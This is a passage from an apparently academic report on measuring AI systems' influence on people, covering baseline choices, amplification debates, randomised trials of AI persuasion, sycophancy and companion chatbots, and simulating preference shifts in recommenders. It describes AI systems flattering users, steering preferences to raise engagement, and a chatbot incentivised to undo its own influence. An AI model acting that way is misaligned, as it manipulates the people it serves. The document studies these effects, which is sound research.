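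The stepwise baseline removes this incentive. The chatbot is penalized 0.5 for the first month, when he would have kept smoking without its help. After that, he would stay off cigarettes even if the chatbot said nothing more, so it receives no further penalty and the total is 9.5. Talking him back into smoking would be a new departure from the baseline and would lower the total to 9. In the vase simulation, the agent with the stepwise baseline avoided offsetting under every distance measure the researchers used.

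Definition 6 compares whole paths, so returning the man to his old habit would not erase the influence. Developers give the chatbot an incentive to offset its influence when they add up the distance from the baseline over time or check only where the person ends up. A strict ban on any influence would avoid this incentive, but it would also stop the chatbot from helping in the first place.

### If the system fell silent now

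Applied to people, the stepwise baseline is what would happen if the system went silent from now on. This matches a decision operators face: whether to let a system continue. But it also takes everything the system has already done as given, which causes two problems.

One problem is that effects can be delayed. Suppose a chatbot suggests to a man in January that his sister may be lying to him, and by March he has stopped speaking to her. A comparison in January would show a slight doubt at most. In March he would be suspicious whether or not the chatbot fell silent, so the comparison would show nothing. Krakovna and colleagues faced this problem with an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt, where it breaks two steps later. They start from the state with the action and the state without it, let both run on with the agent inactive, and compare the futures. For people, this requires two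 forecasts of the same person, and therefore a model of how users change.

The other problem is dependence. Suppose a woman who has used an AI companion for two years scores 6 on a ten-point scale of loneliness. She would score 4 if she had never had it, and 8 if it stopped responding today. The companion has made her 2 points lonelier than if she had never had it, but she is 2 points less lonely than she would be if it stopped responding. The more a system makes people depend on it, the better it looks by the second comparison.

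Krakovna and colleagues illustrate a similar weakness with an agent driving along a winding road. If the agent did nothing at any moment, the car would crash and spill any coffee in it. The agent therefore receives no penalty for spilling the coffee while driving safely. When doing nothing leads to a disaster, the comparison doesn't penalize any smaller harm that the disaster would also have caused.

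### Feeds that cannot be empty

A recommender has no obvious no-op action, because a page with nothing on it is no longer a recommender. Removing the page measures the effect of the whole platform. To isolate the effect of how the platform selects content, a researcher has to compare it with another selection method, and each alternative will also affect users. Kanwal and Tran conclude from research on tools and media that systems which structure interaction are "never neutral", because any design makes some actions easier and others harder.

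In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues define *natural preference shifts* as the way a user's preferences would develop if the user were "omniscient", meaning that they could directly access and process all the content and had full control over how their preferences changed. No such user exists, so the researchers use randomly selected content as a stand-in. They argue that random choice at least removes the recommender's agency, since a system that picks at random cannot steer anyone towards preferences that suit it. Random choice is also easy to specify and reproduce.

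But a user who sees random content is in a different position from one who can see everything. Suppose a platform has a million videos, of which 100 are about repairing clocks, and a clock enthusiast watches 50 videos a day. An omniscient user could go straight to all 100. With random selections, she would come across one every 200 days on average, and her interest might well fade. A recommender that simply gave her what she was looking for would then appear to have influenced her. Random content also reflects the catalogue, so if most of the political videos on a platform favour one party, a random selection will favour it too.

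Carroll and colleagues also describe random recommendations as an approximation to having no recommender. This is a separate claim, because the two baselines can give different results. In the news app example, support for the closure was 35 percent with random articles and 48 percent with no app. A researcher who uses random content should therefore report that the comparison measures the effect of selecting content rather than showing it at random.

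Another candidate is a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Users have at least chosen these accounts, and they can understand the rule. Sometimes there is also real data, as when Twitter introduced an algorithmic timeline in 2016 and kept 1 percent of users on the chronological one. However, *What Will "Amplification" Mean in Court?* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2022) argues that this order is not neutral either. It favours accounts that post often, has no defence against spam and can contain more material that comes close to breaking a platform's rules. It also doesn't suit every platform. On YouTube or Spotify, a chronological list of every new item would be useless, and on Facebook someone would have to decide whether the feed includes posts from groups or posts that friends have commented on.

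Companies often compare a new version with the previous one. This gives them real data and matches the decision they have to make. But it treats the previous version's influence as normal. If each of five updates raises support for some view by 2 points, support rises by 10 points in total, but each comparison shows only 2.

### The debate about algorithmic amplification

Researchers and lawmakers have argued about these baselines for years in debates over *algorithmic amplification*, where an algorithm gives some content more reach than it would otherwise have had. Carroll and colleagues draw the parallel in an appendix to their 2024 paper, noting that a chronological feed is perhaps the most common baseline in this research and that others include random recommendations, a different recommender and no platform at all.

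Stray and colleagues were responding to proposed laws in the United States and Europe that used the word "amplification" without defining it precisely. They imagined a judge with access to all of a platform's internal data who must decide whether the platform amplified a defamatory article. The judge would still have to choose a baseline, decide whether seeing a headline counts as exposure, and set a threshold, such as 10 percent more readers than under the baseline. They advised against putting the term into law and suggested plainer statements, such as that an item's reach was a certain percentage greater in one named system than it would have been in another.

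A year later, in *Making Amplification Measurable*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) turned this into a definition. *Relative algorithmic amplification* is the change in how widely content spreads under one algorithm compared with a named alternative, while user behaviour stays constant. They see no universally correct baseline and recommend comparing more than two algorithms. They also want researchers to state the period a result applies to, because in some experiments users took three to six months to adapt to a change. Over a longer period, journalists and rival platforms adapt as well.

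Their advice to name the baseline and the period applies directly to influence on people, but the rest of the definition is harder to apply. Stray and colleagues measure how often people see an item, and they try to hold users' behaviour constant to isolate the algorithm's contribution. A researcher studying influence, however, wants to measure how users change. Suppose two versions of the news app show every reader the same ten articles about the car-free centre, but one puts the favourable articles first. Neither version amplifies anything compared with the other, yet readers may end up with different opinions. An app can also amplify articles with little or no influence, for example by showing twice as many to people who made up their minds long ago.

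### When silence is not neutral

Chatbots can decline to answer, which seems a simpler no-op than recommenders have, but a refusal can itself change what a person believes. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a vaccine causes infertility, which it does not. If she asks a chatbot about it and it refuses to answer, she may suspect that there is something to hide and raise her estimate to 30 percent. An accurate answer would have lowered it to 5 percent. The accurate answer lowers her estimate by 25 percentage points compared with a refusal, but by 15 compared with no conversation.

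If refusal is the no-op, a chatbot that always refuses also has no influence, because any policy scores zero when compared with itself. The 10-point rise in her estimate would disappear from the results. Krakovna and colleagues avoid this by defining a no-op as an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. Even that is ambiguous for a chatbot, because a user who gets no reply to a question about a frightening symptom may conclude that the app has crashed, or that the answer is too bad to give. A baseline in which the conversation never began best avoids these reactions.

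The opposite problem arises when silence is harmful but does not change the person. In the earlier example, a chatbot warned Omar that a herb reacts with his blood thinner, which raised his estimate of the danger from 10 to 90 percent. Suppose instead that the chatbot has information about his medication and the reaction but helps him order the herb without mentioning either. If he would otherwise have bought it on his own, his belief is the same with or without the chatbot, so its influence on that belief is zero.

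That result is correct, but it does not mean that the chatbot behaved well. Suppose that without the chatbot, Omar would have asked a pharmacist and learned of the danger. Then the chatbot lowered his estimate by 80 points. This effect shows up when the baseline is the chatbot's absence, but not when it is a policy of silence.

Some people would prefer to compare the chatbot with a competent human in the same role, such as a pharmacist serving a customer. By that standard, the chatbot falls short by 80 points whether or not Omar would have gone to a pharmacy. Krakovna and colleagues similarly suggest that the baseline for the car on the winding road could be an agent that keeps following the road instead of one that does nothing. They add that such a baseline is hard to define independently of the task. To compare a chatbot with a human professional, we would have to decide which professional,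 how much time they have, and whether to expect ordinary competence or excellence.

A human baseline also gives odd results as a measure of influence. An AI tutor that teaches algebra exactly as well as a good teacher would score zero, even if its pupils had no teacher and would otherwise have learned none. A chatbot that gives sound but basic medical advice in a village without a doctor would score below zero. These comparisons measure whether a system meets a professional standard, which is useful to know, but the standard already includes a judgement about what the system should do for its users. If Omar's chatbot had no influence on his belief, it seems clearer to report that and criticise the chatbot separately for failing to warn him.

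### What people would turn to instead

Omar's pharmacist is a substitute for the chatbot. Most systems have substitutes, and the effect of removing a system depends on what people would use in its place. The 48 percent who would support the car-free centre without the news app could be an average of two different groups. Suppose half of the app's users would switch to a rival app, and 52 percent of them would then support the car-free centre. The other half would use no news app, and 44 percent of them would support it. If support is 50 percent in both groups with the app, the app's influence is −2 points in the first group and +6 in the second, which gives +2 on average.

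Now suppose that the rival is an exact copy of the app and that everyone would switch to it. Removing either app alone changes nothing, so each has zero influence. Removing both might lower support from 50 to 44 percent, which gives them a combined influence of 6 points. Philosophers call this overdetermination. A familiar example is two people who each do enough to cause the same harm.

Both results are useful. A user deciding whether to delete one app should consider what she would read instead, while a government writing rules for all news apps should compare the present with a situation in which no such app exists, or in which all of them follow the rules. A company could exploit the ambiguity by always choosing the comparison with substitutes and claiming that its product makes no difference because users would find the same thing elsewhere, and every competitor could truthfully say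 the same.

Substitutes also change over time. Stray and colleagues note that when a platform changes its algorithm, rivals may alter their own products and some users may switch. People who lose an app might read nothing in its place during the first week but have found something else a year later, so estimates made at those two times could reflect different baselines.

### People whom AI has already shaped

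Every baseline so far, except the one in which the system never existed, starts with people as they are now, after years of using recommenders and, increasingly, chatbots. Even a chronological feed reflects this history, because users choose which accounts to follow from those an algorithm has shown them.

*The Myth of the Algorithm*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, demonstrates the effect with a simulation. A hundred users have interests drawn from the same distribution. An algorithm shows each user the posts closest to their interests, but gives an unearned boost to a favoured group of accounts. Each time a user sees an account, they have a 5 percent chance of following it. After 50 rounds, the researchers divide the number of times the favoured accounts appear under the algorithm by the number of times they would appear in a chronological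 feed. A result above 1 is supposed to show amplification.

By then the favoured accounts have gained so many followers that they also appear often in the chronological feed, so the baseline already includes most of the advantage that the algorithm created. If the algorithm keeps favouring them slightly, the result is below 1, which makes it look as if the algorithm is holding them back. Even a very large boost produces a result only just above 1.

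The same thing can happen with a person's cognitive state. Suppose we change Bob's model so that once he believes in conspiracy theories, he keeps believing in them unless someone shows him corrections, and we add showing corrections to the AI's possible actions. Suppose also that an earlier AI converted him before the study began. His natural evolution is now to remain a conspiracy theorist, so an AI that shows him more conspiracy content has no influence on him, while one that shows him corrections does. This accurately describes what each new AI changes, but "natural" is a misleading word for a state that another AI produced.

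A researcher could try to start the comparison before Bob's first contact with any AI, but there is rarely any data from that time. Comparing him with people who have never used a recommender does not solve the problem, because they probably differ from him in many other ways and live among people who do use recommenders. Most studies can only estimate how much influence a system adds to the influence of earlier systems.

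### Does the definition work without a clean no-op?

Carroll and colleagues accept that a no-op policy is hard to specify in practice. They argue that the idea still helps to analyse the properties of AI systems in theory, and that developers should be more cautious about possible influence where the idea is especially hard to apply.

Bob's original model allows a test of the first claim. Over four steps, an AI that maximises Bob's ratings at the time he gives them does best by always showing him conspiracy content, while one that maximises the ratings of his initial self does best by always doing nothing. Whether either objective creates an incentive for influence depends on the policy that stands in for the AI's absence:

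| Stand-in for the AI's absence | Incentive when the AI maximises Bob's ratings at the time? | Incentive when it maximises his initial self's ratings? |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | yes | no |
| Show the content at random, half the time | yes | yes |
| A previous version that always shows the content | no | yes |

With random content as the baseline, both objectives look influential, because leaving Bob alone also departs from showing him conspiracy theories half the time. Using the previous version as the baseline reverses the original results. So even in a model with two cognitive states and two actions, a claim that an objective creates an incentive for influence needs a justified baseline.

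Other conclusions do not depend on the baseline. Comparing the two policies directly shows that the two objectives lead Bob along different paths, so the choice of objective affects what he comes to believe. At least one of the policies must also influence him whatever the baseline, since a single baseline cannot match two different distributions. However, saying which policy is responsible for changing him requires choosing a baseline.

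The advice to be cautious is sensible because errors are harder to detect when there is no agreed comparison. But the difficulty of defining a no-op is not itself evidence of strong influence. A website that lists train times also has to show something, and it probably has little effect on what its visitors want.

Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by using several baselines, as Stray and colleagues recommend for amplification. In the example of the news app, the results range from −5 to +15 points, so without a reason to prefer one baseline, a researcher cannot tell whether the app raised support for the closure. If the four baselines had instead been 40, 42, 35 and 44 percent, the results would have been +10, +8, +15 and +6. She could then say that the app raised support by at least 6 points compared with every baseline she considered, without deciding which one correctly represents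 the absence of the app.

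## Measuring the difference by experiments with people

Once researchers have chosen a baseline, they can estimate a system's average influence with a randomised trial, which compares two groups of people who differ only by chance. If the comparison group experiences the baseline, its answers estimate the natural evolution, while the other group's answers estimate the outcome under the system's policy.

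### The procedure

Researchers could run a trial of the news app in the city that may close its centre to cars. They would recruit 2,000 people and ask each of them about the closure. A computer would then pick 1,000 at random to use the app for a month, while the other 1,000 went without it. Everyone would answer the same question at the end of the month and again half a year later.

Because a computer makes the choice, who gets the app does not depend on anything about the participants. People who would have come round to the closure anyway, as Ana would have come round to gardening, are about equally common in both groups. Write Y(1) and Y(0) for a person's potential outcomes with and without the app. Random assignment then gives

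E[Y | app group] − E[Y | comparison group] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)],

where E is the average over the population from which the participants come. Researchers can estimate everything on the left, and the right-hand side is the app's average influence.

Say that 50 percent of the app group and 46 percent of the comparison group support the closure after a month. The estimated influence is +4 points. Its standard error is

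√(0.50 × 0.50 / 1,000 + 0.46 × 0.54 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022,

and the 95 percent interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from −0.4 to +8.4 points. If researchers repeated the trial many times, about 95 percent of such intervals would contain the true difference. This one contains zero, so the app may have had no effect on average, but an effect of 8 points is also possible. With 4,000 people in each group, the same percentages would give an interval from +1.8 to +6.2.

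The survey at the start makes the estimate more precise. For answers on a numerical scale, researchers usually fit an equation such as

Y_after = α + τZ + βY_before + error,

where Z is 1 for people in the app group and 0 for the others, and τ is the estimated influence. If first and last answers correlate at 0.8, the interval for τ is only √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 times as wide as it would be without the first survey. Achieving the same precision by recruitment alone would take almost three times as many people.

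What τ means depends on what the comparison group, or *comparison arm*, does in the meantime:

| What the comparison arm does | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | Ordinary life without the assigned system, including whatever people use instead |
| Another activity of the same length | The same time and attention spent on something else |
| Talks to an AI about an unrelated subject | Contact with an AI that is not trying to influence the outcome |
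| Uses a differently designed version of the system | The same product with one feature changed |
| Talks to a person | A human doing the AI's job |

### Persuasion after fourteen minutes and after ten months

In the trials behind *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. Software then matched them at random with an AI persuader, a human persuader or an AI that chatted about something non-political. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, after which people rated the policy again. Participants did not know whether their partner was human.

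The AI's measured effect in the trial depends on the baseline. Compared with the neutral chat, the AI raised agreement by about 13 points. Elite competitive debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points, and the AI raised it by 4.6 points more than they did (95 percent interval 3.1 to 6.1). The first comparison measures the effect of a persuasive conversation on someone who would otherwise not have had one. The second is more useful to a campaign thinking of replacing its skilled persuaders.

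Adding an arm to a trial can also help identify the cause of a difference. In a second trial, the researchers limited one AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed. The unrestricted AI beat debaters who had received extra coaching by 4.1 points, but the restricted one had no advantage over them (0.0 points, −1.7 to 1.6). Much of the difference between AI and people therefore seems to come from how much the AI can write.

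In September 2026, the researchers surveyed the roughly 4,000 people in the three attitude trials again, and 2,782 answered, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9). The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance, so it deserves somewhat less weight than the main results.

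The effect on charitable giving was no longer detectable months later. Right after a single conversation, people who had talked to the AI gave 14.7 percentage points more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than people who had talked to professional canvassers (11.3 to 18.1). When they received another £1 about four and a half months later, the difference was 1.4 points (−2.2 to 5.0). Repeated conversations might have a more lasting effect, but this trial did not test that.

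*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. Additional training made models up to 51 percent more persuasive and different instructions up to 27 percent more, but both tended to make them less accurate. These percentages compare one AI with another. If a model moves people by 8 points, a 51 percent improvement would raise that to about 12 points.

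Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, had AI models argue for a leading candidate before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The models changed candidate preferences more than video adverts typically do. But as Nature Asia (2025) points out, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the results may not carry over to a real campaign. Random assignment makes the groups in a trial comparable, but it doesn't make the trial resemble ordinary life, where few people spend 14 minutes discussing a policy with a stranger.

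### Flattering chatbots

A *sycophantic* chatbot flatters its users or agrees with them too readily. In one of the trials in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. After eight rounds of conversation, those with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than those with the non-sycophantic one (0.81 to 1.26). Their willingness to repair the relationship was 0.49 points lower (0.22 to 0.75).

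The non-sycophantic chatbot also mentioned the other person and their perspective more often, so part of the difference may come from it making people reconsider, rather than from the sycophantic chatbot making them more self-righteous. A third group that talked to nobody would have shown how far each chatbot moved people from where they would otherwise have been.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*, tried to isolate the effect of flattery. They compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that neither agreed nor disagreed, and also included a challenging chatbot and a group without an assigned chatbot. The study followed 1,364 people in the United States over three weeks. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, mostly situations where the user was considering something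 unwise.

People who used the sycophantic chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. If the four groups were equally large, the 95 percent interval is roughly 0.05 to 0.35. The researchers found no significant difference in the time participants spent with other people.

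Comparing against a neutral chatbot helps a developer decide whether to make a product less flattering, but it cannot show whether the flattering version leaves people worse off than no chatbot at all. If people without a chatbot would also have scored 5.70, flattery did damage. If they would have scored 5.51, the neutral chatbot helped and the flattering one had no effect.

The choice of comparison may also explain an apparent disagreement between the two projects. In a separate single-conversation trial with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than the neutral chatbot did. Cheng and colleagues had found a clear effect on people's view of a conflict, but they compared the sycophantic chatbot with one that was more likely to bring up the other side. The questions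 also differed, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

### A month of daily conversations

Some effects take weeks to appear and others fade in that time. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 UK adults talk to an AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less *relationship-seeking*, which included showing emotion, making jokes and talking about itself. They then compared people who had the more relationship-seeking versions with people who had the less relationship-seeking ones.

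In the first session, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was only 4 points, so a one-session trial would have overstated the long-run effect. Such a trial would also have missed other effects. After a month, the warmer versions had raised people's belief that AI systems really are conscious by 4.9 points. In a parallel trial, where participants had a single conversation and answered a month later, the difference was 0.9 points and indistinguishable from zero.

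The month also increased people's wish for future AI companionship, and the increase was 5.8 points larger with the warmer versions (3.2 to 8.5). Sadness at the end of conversations rose too, but mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. The trial's schedule may partly explain this rise, since ordinary users don't have an end date.

Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal matters or politics. Those who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.11). This could mean that personal conversations did harm or that political ones did some good. Comparing both groups with people who had only one conversation suggested the second explanation. But participants were not randomly assigned between the one-conversation and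 month-long trials, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one between topics.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice versions of ChatGPT and to different kinds of conversation for four weeks. Loneliness and time spent socialising both fell slightly over the month in all groups. Because everyone used a chatbot, the trial gives only a before-and-after comparison for the effect of using one at all. Fang and colleagues warn that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

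Participants who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, even after the researchers accounted for how lonely they were at the start. But participants chose how long to use it. Someone whose partner moved out in the second week would probably become lonelier and also use ChatGPT more. To find out whether longer use causes loneliness, researchers would have to assign the length of use at random.

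### Words people would have used anyway

People who work on the same task start to use the same words even without an AI, so it is easy to overestimate an AI's influence on language. Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024), in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, had 97 people answer five customer complaints with help from ChatGPT. The chatbot suggested warm and empathetic replies for a random half of them and formal replies for the rest. Each participant then talked face to face with an interviewer who did not know which version the participant had used.

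The researchers counted how many words in each of a participant's utterances had also appeared in that participant's chatbot conversations. The average was 3.00. They then repeated the count using the chatbot's words to a random participant from the other group. That participant had worked on the same complaints, so words like "response" and "please" overlapped too. Over 2,000 random pairings, the average was 2.79. The difference, about one extra word in every five utterances, is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0185).

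Attributing the whole overlap to the chatbot's style would have exaggerated its effect about fourteenfold. But this method also removes any influence the two versions share. If both led people to say "I understand your concern", the phrase would count as part of the baseline. The 0.21 words are therefore the effect of one style rather than the other, and ChatGPT's total effect on how people speak could be larger.

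In a second experiment, 20 teams solved a puzzle over video while a voice assistant played recorded hints. Riedl and colleagues compared the terms the assistant had just used with other terms it had not hinted at in that period. The teams' use of the assistant's words for central parts of the puzzle rose by 6 percentage points (interval roughly 2 to 10). This comparison also accounts for terms that spread through a team without any help.

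Changes in the language of a whole society are harder to attribute to AI. Communications of the ACM's *Role Reversals* describes an analysis of 740,000 hours of talks and podcasts from before and after the release of ChatGPT, which found that people increasingly used words typical of chatbots. The rise of these particular words makes an AI influence plausible, but no comparison group lived through the same years without ChatGPT, so the estimate depends on an assumption about how speech would have changed otherwise.

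### Leaving Facebook and changing the feed

Researchers had already been running such trials on social media for years. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid a random group of US Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Compared with people who kept their accounts, this group knew less about the news (by 0.19 standard deviations), had less polarised political views (0.16) and had higher wellbeing (0.09). They also watched more television alone and saw more of their friends and family, so the trial compared Facebook with these substitutes.

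*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger trial, run before the next presidential election. Nearly 20,000 Facebook users left the platform, some for six weeks and the rest for only one. This time, the estimated effects on polarisation were close to zero, while political participation fell, mainly online. The two trials differed in year, length and participants, and it's hard to say which of these differences mattered.

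In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) kept people on the platforms around the same election but gave a random group of them chronological feeds for three months. These users spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram and saw more political and more untrustworthy content, but the researchers detected no significant change in polarisation or political knowledge.

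The 2018 deactivation trial measured the effect of the whole platform, while the feed trial only compared two ways of ordering posts. If both orderings polarise people equally, the feed trial will show no difference, however large the platform's effect is. The two results together therefore don't show that the algorithm plays no part in Facebook's polarising effect.

A trial that only switches an algorithm off can miss influence the algorithm has already had. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved some of users' political opinions in a conservative direction, but switching from the algorithm to the chronological feed had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists,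 and they kept following them after it was switched off.

Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter*, compared users of the personalised timeline with a long-running, randomised holdout group of nearly two million accounts that Twitter had left on the chronological timeline. In six of the seven countries they studied, the algorithm amplified the mainstream political right more than the left. The experiment measured which posts people saw, not what they came to believe.

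### When the groups do not stay separate

Random assignment does not prevent people in the comparison group from using another AI. Among the UK adults in Kirk and colleagues' trial, 33 percent had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the previous year. If a chatbot raises some score by 10 points, and 40 percent of the comparison group use a similar chatbot on their own, the comparison group's average rises by 4 points and the measured difference is 6 points instead of 10.

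Researchers can detect the use of substitutes by asking both groups what else they used. If everyone in the first group and 40 percent of the second used a chatbot, dividing the 6-point difference between the groups by the gap in use gives 6 / (1 − 0.4) = 10 points. This estimates the effect on people whose use depended on the assignment, and it assumes that being assigned a chatbot affects people only through using one. If the chosen baseline includes substitutes, the 6-point difference needs no correction.

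Where possible, it's simpler to prevent human persuaders from using AI-written text. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the researchers disabled copying and pasting so that people could not paste in such text. This kept the comparison clean, but it may have slowed down people who would normally paste in prepared answers.

Effects can also spread from one group to the other through conversation. Riedl and colleagues' interviews show how this might happen, since participants used the chatbot's words in a conversation with someone else. Suppose an app raises support for a policy by 10 points among its users, who then persuade friends in the comparison group, raising support there by 3 points. The measured difference is only 7 points because the app changed opinions in both groups. Twitter's holdout group had a similar problem, because people with chronological timelines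 still saw posts that others had found through the algorithm and shared.

If people in the comparison group who know many users of the system differ from those who know few, the system's influence may be spreading to that group. This evidence is only suggestive, since sociable people may differ in other ways. It is better to assign whole offices, schools or towns to one group or the other, so that people mostly talk to others in their own group.

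Randomizing by place makes the results less precise, because people in the same place tend to resemble each other. If m is the number of people in each place and ρ is the correlation between their answers, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 1,000 people in 20 offices of 50 and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, so the trial is about as informative as one with 290 people whose answers are uncorrelated.

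### When people drop out

Dropout can create an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose half of the people in each group support a policy, and a chatbot that argues for it changes nobody's mind but annoys the policy's opponents. Out of 100 people assigned to the chatbot, 10 opponents leave before the final survey. Support among those who remain is 50 out of 90, or 56 percent, while it is still 50 percent in the comparison group.

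Different dropout rates between groups are a warning sign, and so are different initial answers among the participants who remain. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, about 5 percent of people dropped out after being matched with a partner, but in two of the four trials the rate differed between groups. The researchers used *Lee bounds* to check whether this difference could explain the AI's advantage, and it could not.

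The method works by removing people from the group with less dropout until the response rates match. Say that each group starts with 1,000 people, and that 950 answer the final survey in the chatbot group and 900 in the comparison group. In the chatbot group, 570 of the 950 support a policy, or 60 percent. In the comparison group, 450 of the 900 do, or 50 percent. The researcher removes 50 people from the chatbot group in the two most extreme ways:

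- If all 50 are supporters, 520 of the remaining 900 support the policy, and the effect is +7.8 points.
- If all 50 are opponents, 570 of the remaining 900 support it, and the effect is +13.3 points.

Among people who would have answered in either group, the effect lies between these values, apart from sampling error. The method assumes that being in the chatbot group affects dropout in only one direction, so it can't make some people leave and others stay. That assumption would fail if the annoying chatbot also kept some bored people from dropping out.

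### When a trial finds nothing

A trial that finds no significant effect may have been too short. Participants in Fang and colleagues' trial used ChatGPT for an average of about five minutes a day over four weeks, which is little compared with years of heavy use. Ibrahim and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the effects they found after three weeks would grow or level off. A trial probably ended too early if a measure was still changing at the last survey. It is more reassuring if the measure had levelled off, but habits and relationships can take longer than a month to respond.

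The trial may also have been too small to detect an effect. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people either to chat with the companion chatbot Replika or to play word games for at least 10 minutes a day over 21 days. They found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. If the two groups were about equal in size, the 95 percent interval for a simple comparison of final scores would extend roughly 0.29 standard deviations either side of the estimate. Adjusting for initial scores would narrow this, perhaps to about 0.2.

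Such a trial could easily miss an effect as large as the 0.20 standard deviations that Ibrahim and colleagues found for social satisfaction. Without the adjustment, it would have only about a 27 percent chance of detecting it. Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported a greater impact on their social lives. Participants were not randomly assigned their view of the chatbot, so this correlation doesn't show that seeing a chatbot as humanlike causes the impact.

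Kirk and colleagues' null result for emotional health is much more informative. The difference between the warmer and colder versions was 0.00 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05, so an average difference of 0.20 over those four weeks is very unlikely. However, the study compared two versions of an AI, so this result would miss any effect that both had equally. Without adjusting for initial scores, researchers need about 390 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.20 standard deviations, and about 6,300 for an effect of 0.05.

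## Predicting influence before deployment with a model of users

A trial measures a system's influence by exposing people to it, and switching the system off does not always undo the effect, as the trial on X showed. Trials also take weeks and compare only a few versions of a system. Exposure is a bigger problem when developers train a recommender by *reinforcement learning*, in which the system tries actions and gradually favours those that bring more reward over its horizon. Training it on real people would expose them to many policies that nobody would choose to release, including any that raise engagement by changing what users want.

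In their 2022 paper on recommenders, Carroll and colleagues propose estimating a policy's influence before it is deployed, using records the platform already has. Their method learns from past clicks how users' preferences change, then simulates those users under the new policy.

### From clicks to simulated users

The records contain the *slates* a user saw, meaning the lists of items the recommender offered at each step, and the item the user picked from each. They don't contain preferences, so the method has to assume a rule that links preferences to choices. Carroll and colleagues represent a user's preferences at step t as a list of numbers, u_t, and each item as a list x of the same length. Multiplying the matching entries and adding them up gives x·u_t, the value of the item to the user, which they call engagement. The rule is then

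P(user picks x) ∝ (share of the slate made up of x) × e^(β x·u_t).

This is the Boltzmann rule again, adjusted for how much of the slate each kind of item fills. The number β sets how reliably users pick what they value most. If half the items in a slate have value 1 and the other half have value 0.5, a user picks from the better half 62 percent of the time when β is 1 and 88 percent of the time when β is 4.

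With this rule, the estimate works as follows:

1. A neural network takes in a user's slates and choices so far and outputs a probability distribution over the user's preferences at the next step.
2. The choice rule converts that distribution and the next slate into a probability for each item the user could pick.
3. Training compares these probabilities with the item the user really picked, and adjusts the network so that the real choice becomes more probable.
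4. To forecast a new policy, the researcher lets that policy choose a slate, draws a choice at random from the predicted probabilities, and adds both to the user's history. Repeating this up to the horizon produces one possible future, and averaging many futures gives a distribution of preferences at each step.

Running the fourth step with random slates, which stand in for the recommender's absence, gives the baseline.

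Earlier recommenders have already changed some users, so Carroll and colleagues train a second network to infer a user's initial preferences from their later choices. A third network then simulates how that user would have developed under a different policy from the beginning. These estimates can go back only as far as the platform's records.

The choice rule is a strong assumption, but Carroll and colleagues argue that the method needs it or something like it. The standard algorithm for learning both hidden states and their link to behaviour requires that the states change in a simple, linear way and that the number of hidden variables is known. People probably satisfy neither condition. Even with the rule, the records may not be enough to determine what a user prefers. Someone who is equally likely to pick a sports video or a cooking video might like both equally, or might love one of them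 without the network being able to identify which. Both descriptions predict the next choice equally well. This ambiguity caused little trouble in their simulations, but there the researchers knew the true preferences and could check the network's estimates against them.

### A distance that can be negative

To evaluate the simulated changes, Carroll and colleagues pick some *safe shifts*, which are changes in preference that the evaluator has decided to trust, and flag policies that depart from them. They use two: no change from the initial preferences, and the natural shifts that occur under random slates. They define the distance between the preferences a policy π produces and the trusted ones as

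D = Σ_t E[x_t·u_t^π − x_t·u_t^safe],

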